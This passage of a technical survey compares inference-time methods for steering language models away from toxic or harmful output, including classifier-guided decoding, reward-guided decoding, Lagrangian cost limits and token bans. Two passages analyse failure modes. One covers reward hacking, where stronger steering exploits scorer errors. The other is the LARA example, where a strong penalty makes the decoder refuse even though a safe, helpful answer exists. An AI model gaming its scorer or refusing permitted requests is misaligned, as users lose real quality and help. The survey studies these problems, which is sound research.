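The other task was to write about a topic defined by a list of words. A method set by hand added a fixed bonus to the logit of each listed word. FUDGE used a learned adjustment, raising tokens that made the listed words more likely to appear later. The comparison is direct because both methods used the same list and base model, and both made graded adjustments. Human raters judged 75% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, compared with 49% for the fixed bonus, and rated their fluency 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.5. The fixed bonus often made the model repeat the listed words. These results support learning the adjustment instead of setting it by hand, although Yang and Klein did not test FUDGE on toxicity. They also stress that FUDGE cannot guarantee the desired property, because the classifier only approximates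 V and the decoder considers only 200 tokens.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, made the connection to V explicit. Their method adds a "prefix scorer" to a frozen model, and they compared two ways of training it:

- The FUDGE approach uses the final score of a sampled response as the target for each of its prefixes. Mudgal and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, this leads to the same solutions as training on V directly, provided that the base model wrote the responses.
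- Their own approach, CD-Q, uses the scorer's estimates one token later, averaged with the base model's probabilities. In the example above, the target for "should" would be 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.85, or 0.40. Only the end of a response needs a real score, and the responses can come from any source.

Controlled Decoding multiplies each token's probability by e^(λV) instead of V, where λ sets the strength. Mudgal and colleagues derive this from a trade-off at each step between the expected gain in V and the KL divergence from the base model. The exponential weighting is the unique best solution, which helps explain why so many methods arrive at the same formula.

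With the score Mudgal and colleagues used to steer for helpfulness and harmlessness, Controlled Decoding penalises tokens with a small chance of a very bad ending more heavily than conditioning on a safe ending would. The score was the logarithm of a classifier's probability, so V was an average of logarithms. Suppose a token leads equally often to responses with classifier probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Conditioning would multiply the token's probability by the average, 0.50. Controlled Decoding with λ at 1 would multiply it by only about 0.10, because the average of the logarithms is −2.3.

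The experiments used a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as both the base model and the starting point for the scorers. Token-by-token steering worked well for making responses longer, but it barely improved helpfulness and harmlessness as judged by a larger PaLM 2 model. The scorers may have been too inaccurate. Given two complete responses, they identified the one people preferred about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 71% for the reward model that supplied their training scores.

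The same scorers were much more useful when the decoder sampled several blocks of text and kept the one with the highest value. Mudgal and colleagues tried blocks of up to 32 tokens, and larger blocks generally gave better results. The scorers could evidently rank longer passages better than single next tokens, which often differ little in value. Choosing the best of several complete responses worked better still.

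Mudgal and colleagues used their scorer on larger PaLM 2 models without retraining it, and it performed about as well as choosing among complete responses. This is surprising because V depends on how a particular base model would continue the text, so a scorer for one model should be wrong for another. The models came from the same family, which probably helped.

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023), or RAD, also trains on every prefix. It fine-tunes the smallest GPT-2 on texts scored from 0 to 1 for the property of interest. After each token, the model predicts a score, and the training loss compares this prediction with the final score of the text. During decoding, RAD adds a multiple of the predicted score to the logit of each likely token. The reward model handles text only from left to right, so it can reuse earlier computations and process only the new token as the text grows. Its score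 estimates how texts in the training set ended, so RAD resembles FUDGE trained on other people's writing.

### Scoring fragments with a model of complete responses

Training a separate scorer on prefixes is extra work, and many developers already have a reward model, which rates complete responses. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, applied such a model to unfinished text. For each of the base model's k most likely tokens, the decoder appends the token to the prefix, asks the reward model for a score r and computes

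new score = base model's score + w × r(prefix + token)

ARGS then picks the token with the highest new score or samples one based on those scores. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses ARGS as its token-level baseline.

Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that they had trained on helpful and harmless responses. With w at 1.5 and k at 10, the average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding. This is weak evidence of better responses, because the reward model that measured the improvement also steered the text. GPT-4 provided more independent support by rating ARGS as equal to or better than greedy decoding in 64.33% of comparisons. The average reward began to fall when w became too large. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight favours tokens that score well immediately, even if they make the whole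 response worse.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, identified a more basic problem. A reward model learns from pairs of complete responses, and its training loss is the average of

−ln σ(r(preferred response) − r(rejected response))

where σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Fragments do not appear in this formula. Rashid and colleagues proved that a model can therefore minimise the loss while giving fragments any scores at all. It might, for example, give every fragment a score of 0 and only complete responses their correct scores. ARGS would then add 0 to the score of every candidate, and the base model would write the whole response unsteered until the last token.

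PARGS trains the reward model on prefixes of both responses in each pair and treats the prefix of the preferred response as preferred. This label will often be wrong for an individual pair, since two responses may begin equally well. With enough data, however, the difference between two prefixes' scores reflects how likely the first is to lead to the preferred response. The score resembles V, but depends on the responses in the preference data rather than on what the base model would write.

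Rashid and colleagues compared the methods on summaries of Reddit posts by GPT-2 Large. A separate reward model, which had not taken part in the steering, rated 100 summaries from each:

| | Average reward | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.11 | 0.28 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | 0.21 |
| PARGS, greedy | 2.06 | 0.20 |
| PARGS, sampling | 2.36 | 0.20 |

The gap between ARGS and the greedy version of PARGS is the clearest evidence for training on prefixes, since both choose the token with the highest score. But ARGS did much better than the base model, so its scores for fragments were far from arbitrary. The proof shows what the training loss allows, while real reward models evidently apply some of what they have learned to unfinished text, though a developer cannot rely on this. In a translation test, ARGS lowered the average quality score from 31.7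 to 29.4 and PARGS raised it to 33.2, but the uncertainty of about 3.5 points on each figure was larger than either change.

The advantage was also smaller in dialogue, which is closer to the problem of harmful responses. When Rashid and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B towards helpful and harmless answers, PARGS had an average reward of −0.88. The best other method that steered a frozen model and wrote a single response averaged −0.97. The standard errors were about 0.2, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

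Rashid and colleagues also list RAD among the methods that learn only from complete texts. This grouping seems too broad, because RAD's loss includes a prediction for every prefix, and their proof applies only to a loss that uses only complete texts.

### A boundary inside the model's own representations

*Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents SASA, a method that needs no second model. SASA uses h, the list of numbers from which the base model computes its logits. If toxic and non-toxic texts produce different values of h, a simple boundary between the two groups can serve as a classifier.

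To find the boundary, Ko and colleagues ran about 2 million human-rated online comments through the base model and recorded h at the last token of each. They treated a comment as non-toxic only if its toxicity rating was exactly zero, which gave 1.4 million non-toxic and 0.6 million toxic comments. They then computed the average h of each group and a shared covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers vary together. The boundary follows from a formula, so there is no classifier to train step by step. With u for the direction that best separates the groups and h_mid for the midpoint between their averages, the margin of a text is

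m = u · (h − h_mid) / |u|

Text with a positive margin is on the non-toxic side. During decoding, SASA computes the margin with each likely token added, uses a softmax to convert the margins into scores that sum to 1, and adds β times each score to that token's logit. Ko and colleagues show that this gives the best trade-off between high softmax scores and low KL divergence from the base model, but this doesn't mean that the margins are accurate.

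SASA's margin describes the text up to the candidate token and does not directly estimate V. Its boundary comes from complete comments, so the concern about ARGS applies here too. SASA may still anticipate some problems, because the base model uses h to predict what comes next, so h contains information about likely continuations. In one example, the prefix was an insulting message that ended with "I wish you". The sentence was not yet a death wish, but the margin already favoured other tokens, and SASA lowered the probability of continuing with "die" from 0.03 to 0.003.

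The penalty can also have nearly the same effect as a ban. For another toxic prompt, the candidates were "and", "which", "even", "as" and "so". The base model gave "even" a probability of 0.04, and SASA raised it to 0.99, leaving almost nothing for the other four.

Ko and colleagues compared SASA with RAD on RealToxicityPrompts, again with 25 continuations per prompt. At the highest strength they tried, with β at 500 for both methods, the results were:

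| Base model and prompts | Steering | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, non-toxic prompts | None | 0.327 | 0.191 | 6.6 |
| | RAD | 0.114 | 0.012 | 10.1 |
| | SASA | 0.083 | 0.008 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, non-toxic prompts | None | 0.323 | 0.190 | 5.1 |
| | RAD | 0.143 | 0.027 | 6.4 |
| | SASA | 0.101 | 0.021 | 7.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, prompts that reliably provoke toxicity | None | 0.870 | 0.974 | 5.3 |
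| | RAD | 0.481 | 0.499 | 7.3 |
| | SASA | 0.426 | 0.447 | 7.2 |

SASA reached lower toxicity in every case, but it raised perplexity more on non-toxic prompts. At a perplexity of about 10 on GPT-2 Large, RAD's average maximum toxicity was 0.114 and SASA's was 0.191, so RAD had the better trade-off there.

The ranking reversed with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a newer model with safety training. On the provocative prompts, its average maximum toxicity was 0.727 without steering. At a perplexity of 7.4, RAD lowered this to 0.408 and SASA to 0.283. At its strongest setting, SASA lowered it to 0.234 and cut the toxicity probability from 0.892 to 0.171. Ko and colleagues suggest that safety training makes toxicity easier to read from h. This would explain why SASA did less well on GPT-2, and it means developers have to check the boundary separately for each base model.

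SASA also did better than RAD on AttaQ, a set of questions designed to elicit harmful answers. Llama-2-7B's average maximum toxicity fell from 0.468 to 0.142 with SASA and to 0.264 with RAD. However, Perspective API scored these answers too, and it could rate a polite but dangerous answer as non-toxic.

Many of SASA's remaining failures on the provocative prompts contained a single swearword in an otherwise milder sentence. Also banning 403 words lowered average maximum toxicity on Llama-2-7B from 0.426 to 0.178, but raised perplexity from 7.2 to 19.7.

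### Summing over continuations with a simpler model

TRACE (Yidou-Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) computes the sum over continuations with a hidden Markov model (HMM) instead of the base model, which makes the calculation easy. At each position, an HMM is in one of a fixed number of hidden states, and that state determines the probabilities of the current token and of the next state. An HMM has no other memory, so two prefixes that lead to the same state give every continuation the same probability.

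The score for the finished text must also be simple. TRACE uses a classifier that gives each token a weight and multiplies the weights to obtain the probability that the text is non-toxic. The expected product can then be computed backwards from the end. If B_k(s) is the expected product of the next k weights from state s, then

B_k(s) = Σ_s' T(s, s') × A(s') × B_(k−1)(s')

T(s, s') is the probability of moving from state s to state s', A(s') is the average weight of the tokens that s' produces, and B_0 is 1.

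Suppose there are only two states, "calm" and "hostile". The average weight is 1 in the calm state and 0.6 in the hostile one. A calm state stays calm with probability 0.9, and a hostile state stays hostile with probability 0.7. With one token to go, the expected product is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96 from the calm state and 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72 from the hostile one. Repeating the calculation with these results gives 0.91 and 0.59 for two tokens. Each further token requires the same short calculation, even though it multiplies the number of possible continuations by the size of the vocabulary. The decoder can compute these values once and store them. It then only needs to know how likely each state is after adding a candidate token.

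The answer is exact for the HMM and its classifier, but both are much cruder than the models they stand in for. A classifier that multiplies one weight per token ignores word order and context. It can detect that a harmless token will lead to an insult, but it will probably miss the hostility in "go back where you came from". TRACE therefore checks mostly for upcoming toxic words, so it has much the same limitation as the fixed table in VOCAB-SHIFT.

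HMMs also make poor use of the prefix. In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (2026), Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues gave a standard HMM the text "they fired the coach after just one" and then replaced "coach" with "employee". Its predictions for the next word barely changed, even though "season" is much more plausible after "coach". Their method, LTLA, which first appeared in November 2025, uses a single trained layer to estimate the HMM's current hidden state from h, which the base model has already computed. It uses the HMM only to predict the text that follows. The decoder then updates the estimate for all candidate tokens at once, without running the base model again for each one.

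The HMM was trained on 10 million continuations generated by GPT-2 Large. Using h lowered the HMM's perplexity by 60% for the next token and by about 10 to 15% over whole continuations. But the HMM's hidden state remains a bottleneck because, with 4,096 (2^12) states, it can carry at most 12 bits of information about the prefix.

| | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
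| GPT-2 Large | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.6 |
| TRACE | 0.163 | 0.016 | 29.8 |
| LTLA | 0.152 | 0.015 | 29.8 |

Both methods removed most of the measured toxicity. Perplexity rose modestly, and the variety of word pairs hardly changed. LTLA represents the prefix better, but this made little difference, perhaps because the simple classifier is now the main limitation.

The full comparison by Yidou-Weng and colleagues probably overstates these methods' lead over their competitors, because it appears to combine figures from several papers. It uses the toxicity probability of 0.128 that Liu and colleagues reported for DExperts, but unsteered GPT-2 Large scored 0.520 in their test, not the 0.254 given in the comparison. A comparison by Ko and colleagues lists 0.021 for DExperts and 0.191 for GPT-2 Large. Both comparisons give DExperts a perplexity of 32.41, so they probably describe the same texts scored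 by different versions of Perspective API, a possibility that Ko and colleagues also raise.

Comparing each method with the unsteered model in the same study roughly corrects for differences between the studies. LTLA lowered the toxicity probability by 94%. In the comparison by Ko and colleagues, DExperts lowered it by 89%, RAD by 94% and SASA by 96%. LTLA may be better at preserving fluency, since it raised perplexity by 17%, whereas RAD and SASA raised it by 52% and 83% at these settings. Part of this gap could come from differences in how the studies generated and measured text.

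Most of these tests stop after about 20 tokens, which leaves little room for text to become toxic gradually. Yidou-Weng and colleagues also generated 1,000-token continuations with GPT-2 Large. LTLA, looking 128 tokens ahead at each step, lowered maximum toxicity from 0.369 to 0.156 and what the paper calls average toxicity from 0.226 to 0.006, while perplexity stayed at about 13.7, so the effect does not wear off quickly. However, the unsteered model scored no worse than in the short test, even though longer texts have more chances to include something toxic. A single score for a long text may not reflect a brief toxic passage.

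Yidou-Weng and colleagues also used a collection of hateful memes to test LTLA on a newer base model, Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, which writes captions for images. Maximum toxicity was 0.249 without steering, 0.224 with an instruction to avoid toxic language and 0.188 with LTLA. Perplexity was 2.36, 2.46 and 3.56, respectively. The LTLA setup they describe already includes such an instruction, so the drop from 0.224 to 0.188 measures the effect of the look-ahead itself better than the drop from 0.249 does.

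## How strong should the penalty be?

Each method so far has a number that sets its strength, such as 2 for DExperts or up to 500 for SASA. These numbers are not comparable, because each multiplies a score with its own scale. A more systematic approach is to choose an acceptable average level of harm and calculate the strength from that.

### The best trade-off between score and change

Steering raises the average score by moving the output away from what the base model would have written. Let p(y) be the base model's probability of a complete response y, q(y) the steered probability and s(y) the learned score. If β is the price, in units of score, of one unit of KL divergence, the aim is to choose q to maximise

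E_q[s] − β KL(q ‖ p)

where E_q[s] is the average score of responses drawn from q. Written out as a single sum over responses, this is

β Σ_y q(y) ln( p(y) e^(s(y)/β) / q(y) )

The terms p(y) e^(s(y)/β) do not add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution, q*(y) = p(y) e^(s(y)/β) / Z, and the objective becomes

β ln Z − β KL(q ‖ q*)

Only the second part depends on q, and its KL divergence is zero only when q equals q*, so q* is the unique best choice. q* is the exponential tilt with strength 1/β, so a lower β means stronger steering. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives this proof.

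Mudgal and colleagues applied this result to one token at a time, while here it applies to complete responses. The formula is much older than language models. Physicists call q* a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists derived it in the 2000s. Researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

### Turning a limit on harm into a penalty

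A single score hides any conflict between helpfulness and safety. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use two: a reward r for helpfulness and a cost c for harm. They set a limit τ on the average cost and look for the best distribution that respects it:

maximise E_q[r] − β KL(q ‖ p), subject to E_q[c] ≤ τ

Their method, LARA, replaces the limit with a price λ for each unit of cost. This price is a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for optimising under a constraint. The objective is now

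E_q[r − λc] − β KL(q ‖ p) + λτ

The last term does not depend on q, so for any λ the best distribution is the tilt with r − λc as its score. The right λ is the lowest value that keeps the average cost within the limit. If the average cost is already within the limit without a penalty, λ is zero.

Suppose that a base model is equally likely to give three responses to a question:

| | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.6 | Score at λ = 2 |
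|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: detailed but harmful | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.8 | −1 |
| B: helpful and safe | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C: refusal | 0 | −2 | 0 | 1.2 | 4 |

A decoder that keeps the highest-scoring response picks A when λ is below 0.5, B when it is between 0.5 and 1, and C when it is above 1. Above 1, the decoder refuses even though a safe and helpful answer is available, because the refusal's negative cost raises its score.

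Sampling from the tilt gives a more gradual change. With β at 1, the probabilities and averages are:

| λ | A | B | C | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.64 | 1.34 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 1.96 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 1.73 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.25 | −1.74 |

The average cost falls as λ rises. Increasing λ by a small amount δ multiplies the probability of a response with cost c by e^(−δc/β) before renormalisation, so responses with higher costs lose more. Chittepu and colleagues show that the average cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost divided by β. Because a variance cannot be negative, increasing λ never raises the average cost.

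This lets the decoder's operator find λ by binary search. If the limit is 0 and λ lies between 0 and 2, the first guess is 1. The average cost at 1 is −0.53, which is below the limit, so the penalty is stricter than necessary and λ must be lower. At 0.5 the average cost is 0.53, which is over the limit, so λ must be higher. The next guess, 0.75, meets the limit exactly.

A real model has too many possible responses to add up the cost of each one. Chittepu and colleagues instead generated 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts and scored them. Reweighting these samples by e^((r − λc)/β) gives an estimate of the average cost at any λ without generating new text. They repeated the search for λ on 10,000 random resamples of this data, which took about two minutes, and used the 97.5th percentile of the results. They deliberately made the penalty slightly too strong in case users' prompts differ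 from the calibration prompts.

### How LARA performed

Chittepu and colleagues tested LARA on two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, after training them to follow instructions. The scorers for r and c were trained on BeaverTails, a dataset in which people judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The decoder generated 20 complete responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest r − λc.

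With Llama, they varied the limit on the average cost:

| Limit | λ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | |

The output met every achievable limit. Tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.50 raised λ tenfold but lowered the average cost by only 0.14. At that point, the penalty for one unit of cost cancelled out 17 units of reward. A very high λ is therefore a sign that the limit is close to the safest the base model can manage, and that changing the base model may help more than strengthening the penalty.

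For the main comparison, Chittepu and colleagues set the limit at −4 for Llama and at 0.8 for Qwen, whose responses already had higher costs. The resulting λ values, 0.6 for Llama and 2.0 for Qwen, are not interchangeable because λ depends on the limit and on the scales of the two scorers. For example, doubling every cost and the limit would halve λ.

They evaluated Llama on 1,024 BeaverTails test prompts and Qwen on 256. Two dedicated models, one for helpfulness and one for harm, judged the responses. For Llama, the results were as follows:

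- With no penalty, choosing among 20 responses produced very harmful text. With λ at 2.0 instead of 0.6, the responses were less helpful and only marginally safer.
- At 0.6, this method had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the decoding methods. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, which trains the model's weights on preference data, and about as harmless.
- Three token-level methods (ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q, the version of Controlled Decoding described earlier) were safer than the unsteered model but less helpful.
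- Safe RLHF, which trains the weights with reinforcement learning under a similar limit on cost, did best overall.

The three token-level methods may have been at a disadvantage because the weight on their scores was fixed at 2. CD-Q was the strongest of them, which Chittepu and colleagues attribute to its use of a value function.

The results also depended on the judge. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same responses on a scale of 1 to 10, choosing among 20 responses gave nearly the same helpfulness and harmlessness scores at all three values of λ. GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73 across methods and settings, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated models. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that both of GPT-4o-mini's ratings reflect a general impression of quality, and that the dedicated models are the better test of a method that trades helpfulness against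 harmlessness.

This is plausible, but the correlation could also be high because the safer responses really were more helpful. The dedicated judges may share some of the scorers' errors, since they come from the same project as the Safe RLHF code that the experiment was built on. The case for 0.6 over 2.0 is therefore weaker than it would appear from the dedicated judges' ratings alone.

### What the limit guarantees

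LARA's limit applies to the average cost over prompts and complete responses, not to any single response. In the example above, a λ of 0.75 brings the average cost to exactly zero, but the model still gives the harmful answer 27% of the time. The refusals, which have a cost of −2, offset the harmful answers in the average. A developer who needs to prevent rare but severe harm would need a different kind of limit.

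*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty on the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit. If a decoder applies this penalty to each response separately, refusals no longer get a bonus. With the limit at 0 in the example, the decoder selects B at any penalty above 0.5 per unit of excess cost. When choosing among 10 responses, the method produced over 90% safe responses, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF. Part of this gain probably came from the base model, which also had safety training.

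Chittepu and colleagues prove that the estimated λ approaches the correct one as the calibration set grows, but their bound is so loose that even the guarantee about the average is weak in practice. Suppose that rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, the search covers λ from 0 to 1, and β is 1. The theorem then requires an error term to be below a threshold of at most 0.5. With 20 responses per prompt, one part of that term is already about 345, and getting it under 0.5 would take almost 10 million responses per prompt. The table of limits and achieved costs is better evidence that the calibration works.

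There is no such guarantee at the token level, where Chittepu and colleagues describe LARA as a heuristic. The exact tilt would multiply a token's probability by the average of e^((r − λc)/β) over all possible continuations of the response. Token-level methods instead apply the exponential to a single estimated score for the prefix.

Applying the exponential to a token's average score, instead of averaging the exponentials, can reverse the ranking of two tokens. Suppose that β is 1 and that one token leads equally often to responses with net scores of 2 and −2, while another always leads to 0.5. The exact factors are 3.76 and 1.65, so the first token ranks higher, because later steering can still avoid the bad ending. Applying the exponential to the average scores gives 1 and 1.65, so the second token ranks higher.

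*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) also uses Lagrange multipliers at the token level, with a separate threshold for each secondary criterion, such as harmlessness. It approximates the multipliers anew for every prefix instead of fixing one value in advance, so the penalty adapts to the text so far. However, the method relies on the same kind of score estimates.

### When a stronger penalty makes the output worse

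All of this assumes that the scorer measures harm accurately. A stronger penalty favours the responses with the best scores, including those that score well only because the scorer has made a mistake. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

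For example, a base model might give a good answer 50% of the time and an openly hostile one 49% of the time. In the remaining 1%, the answer is just as hostile but so formally worded that the scorer rates it best of all. If the scores are 1, 0 and 3, the tilt has these effects:

| Strength | Good | Openly hostile | Formally hostile | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
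| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 2.76 |

As the penalty gets stronger, the average score keeps rising, but the share of good answers peaks at 66%, at a strength of about 1.07, and then falls sharply. Adding a KL cost to the objective does not prevent this, because every row of the table already shows the best possible trade-off between score and KL divergence.

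The mathematics behind LARA's binary search explains the difference. As a tilt gets stronger, the average of any quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the score, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. The score's covariance with itself is its variance, which is never negative, so the average score never falls. Real quality improves only while it still tends to rise with the score among the responses that remain likely. LARA can therefore meet its limit on the harm estimated by the scorer while real harm increases.

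Khalaf and colleagues call the point at which true quality starts to fall the hacking threshold. They state a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as the strength increases, both for choosing among N responses and for several related methods. This cannot hold for every scorer, because quality can rise, fall and rise again as N grows if the good responses have scores in two ranges with bad ones in between. A search for the best strength that assumes a single peak could then stop at the wrong one.

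Experiments have repeatedly found that true quality rises and then falls as steering gets stronger. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 study, used one reward model as the standard of true quality and steered with others trained to imitate it. Reinforcement learning and choosing among many responses both over-optimised the imitations. Larger base models reached peak quality at about the same KL divergence as smaller ones, so a more capable base model did not make stronger steering safer. In the reinforcement learning tests, a KL penalty raised the imitation's score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve true quality.

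*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem on school mathematics questions, where an answer is either right or wrong. When the small model Phi-3-Mini generated 8,192 answers to each question and a weak scorer chose one, accuracy was 5.6% lower than without selection. With the best of four scorers, the same procedure raised accuracy by 13.1%. How much selection a system can use before accuracy falls therefore depends heavily on the quality of its scorer.

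A scorer can mislead selection even if it makes errors only at the very top of the scale. In a simulation by Khalaf and colleagues, the scorer was perfect except on the top 5% of 60,000 responses, where it ranked better ones lower. With about 50 or more candidates, a well-chosen softer selection rule gave about 10% higher true quality than always taking the top score. This happens because the best of 50 random responses has a 92% chance of coming from the top 5%. For the 20 responses that LARA uses, the chance is 64%.

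Token-level penalties can fail in the same way at every step. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) scores a token by comparing its probability under a preference-trained model with its probability under the same model before that training. Maximising this score without limits typically produces degenerate text, so the method, like DExperts, excludes tokens for which the comparison is unreliable.

### Remedies for scorer errors

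The most direct remedy is to calibrate the strength against ratings more trustworthy than the scorer. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune uses a sample of responses with both kinds of rating to find the setting where true quality stops improving. It can tune the number of candidates, or the strength in a softer rule that picks each candidate with probability proportional to e^(strength × score). In tests with small scorers trained on partly mislabelled preferences, HedgeTune found the peak in quality. When the scorer was misleading from the start, the best strength was zero.

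Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, also calibrate how much weight to give the base model's probabilities, using 200 examples with known answers. In a multiple-choice science test, they paired a vision-language model with artificial scorers of varying accuracy. When a scorer was no better than guessing and its weight could not be negative, calibration set that weight to zero, and accuracy stayed at the base model's level.

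The gains were smaller with real scorers. On school mathematics, calibrated weights raised one model's accuracy from 44.1% to 64.2%, but the best simple selection rule reached 63.2%. For the strongest model, calibrated sampling reached 83.9% and simple selection reached 84.5%. Calibration seems most useful for protecting against a bad scorer.

Huang and colleagues instead change the form of the penalty, replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which punishes large increases in a response's probability much more heavily. In the best distribution, each response's original probability is then multiplied by how far its score exceeds a cut-off, and responses below the cut-off are dropped. The multiplier grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially.

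In the hostile-answer example, a cut-off of 0 gives factors of 1 for the good answer, 0 for the openly hostile one and 3 for the formally hostile one. The model would then give the good answer 94% of the time, compared with 66% for the best exponential tilt. The example suits this method because the misjudged answer is rare. If that answer were common, even a factor of 3 would do considerable damage.

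With the weak scorer and 8,192 candidates, the chi-squared method changed the 5.6% loss in accuracy to a 0.9% gain, which is within the margin of error. With the best scorer, it gained 12.4%, slightly less than the 13.1% from simple selection. Many of the other differences were not statistically significant, and Huang and colleagues reported the chi-squared results at the best strength they tried. They also prove that no selection rule can fully make up for a poor scorer. In the worst case, the unavoidable loss grows as the scorer's error increases and as good responses from the base model become rarer.

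Another option is to penalise unfamiliar responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a network to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar responses, so a large error marks a response as unusual. The penalty has a weight of 0.8 in the combined score. In tests with up to 512 candidates, quality declined less with this penalty than with softer selection or the chi-squared method alone, and adding either to the penalty brought no clear further benefit. A drawback for safety is that the decoder could also penalise responses to harmless but uncommon requests.

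These remedies still need testing on harmful text. Wang and colleagues list toxicity and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass safety measures) as open questions. Khalaf, Huang and their colleagues measured general response quality or correct answers. Calibration is also harder for harm than for mathematics, because severe failures are rare and a sample of 200 responses may not contain any.

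Training the scorer on more human comparisons should raise the hacking threshold, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that the largest achievable gain in true quality grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, both for choosing among responses and for the exponential tilt. If the gain is proportional to that square root, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would increase the gain by only about 41%.

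## What does a hard constraint guarantee, and what does it distort?

A learned penalty depends on how accurate its scorer is, and the scorer's mistakes affect the output more as steering gets stronger. A hard constraint replaces the scorer with a program that checks each candidate token against a fixed rule and gives zero probability to any token that would break it. No prompt can make the decoder choose such a token. But these rules describe sequences of characters or tokens, while people usually object to what a text means.

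### Masks, phrase bans and grammars

The simplest hard constraint is a token mask, a list of tokens that the decoder bans at every step. The mask doesn't depend on the prefix, so it can block a phrase only by banning one of the phrase's tokens everywhere.

To ban a list of phrases, a program has to track how much of each one the model has just written. Programs often do this with a trie, a tree in which phrases that start with the same tokens share a branch. Suppose that each word is one token and the list contains "go back home" and "go back where you came from". Both phrases share the branch "go", "back" and then split. The decoder blocks "home" only immediately after "go back". Because one phrase can begin in the middle of another, the program must follow every partial match at once. An automaton, a table of states and the moves between them, can combine these partial matches into a single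 current state.

Translation researchers call a ban of this kind a negative lexical constraint. *ParaBank* (2019) contrasts it with a positive constraint, which requires a word or phrase to appear. Translation systems often keep several partial translations at a time and can enforce a ban by discarding any that complete a banned phrase.

A grammar is a set of rules that defines which outputs are allowed, such as all well-formed database queries, rather than which are banned. A parser follows the output as the model writes it, and the decoder masks every token that could not lead to a valid output (*Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, 2025).

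A model's tokens rarely match the units of a grammar. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, describe a small formal language with the operators "bvand", "bvlshr" and "bvor". A model might write "b" and "v" as two tokens. The parser cannot advance until the operator is complete, so a second component, the lexer, tracks the individual characters and allows only tokens that continue one of the three operators. According to *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024), poor alignment between tokens and grammar units can significantly lower accuracy.

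If the implementation is correct, a ban guarantees that no output contains a listed string, and a grammar guarantees that every finished output is valid. An output that reaches the length limit may be cut off halfway through a query. The decoder may also have to backtrack if it reaches a point where every token is forbidden. Neither guarantee covers meaning. A ban on "idiot" allows "fool", and a grammar for database commands may accept one that deletes the wrong records.

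### Bans that hit the wrong words

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, show how a token mask can block far more than intended. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning the first token also bans every other word that starts with the token "cat". Banning a later token instead may only block different words. Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023), in *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, split "decoding" into "deco" and "ding", and either part could appear in other words. The damage grows as more entries are added to the ban list, and Paech and colleagues found token bans unusable at 2,000 entries.

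Jon and colleagues measured the effect of these collisions when translating from English into Czech. For 50 sentences, they banned the content words of a first translation so that the system would have to paraphrase it. They scored the results with COMET, a learned measure of translation quality where higher is better. The original translations scored 0.60. An absolute ban on every token in the listed words lowered the score to −0.34, while a ban on only the complete words lowered it to 0.06. Both scores are poor because the system had lost most of the obvious vocabulary for the meaning, but banning individual tokens did much more damage.

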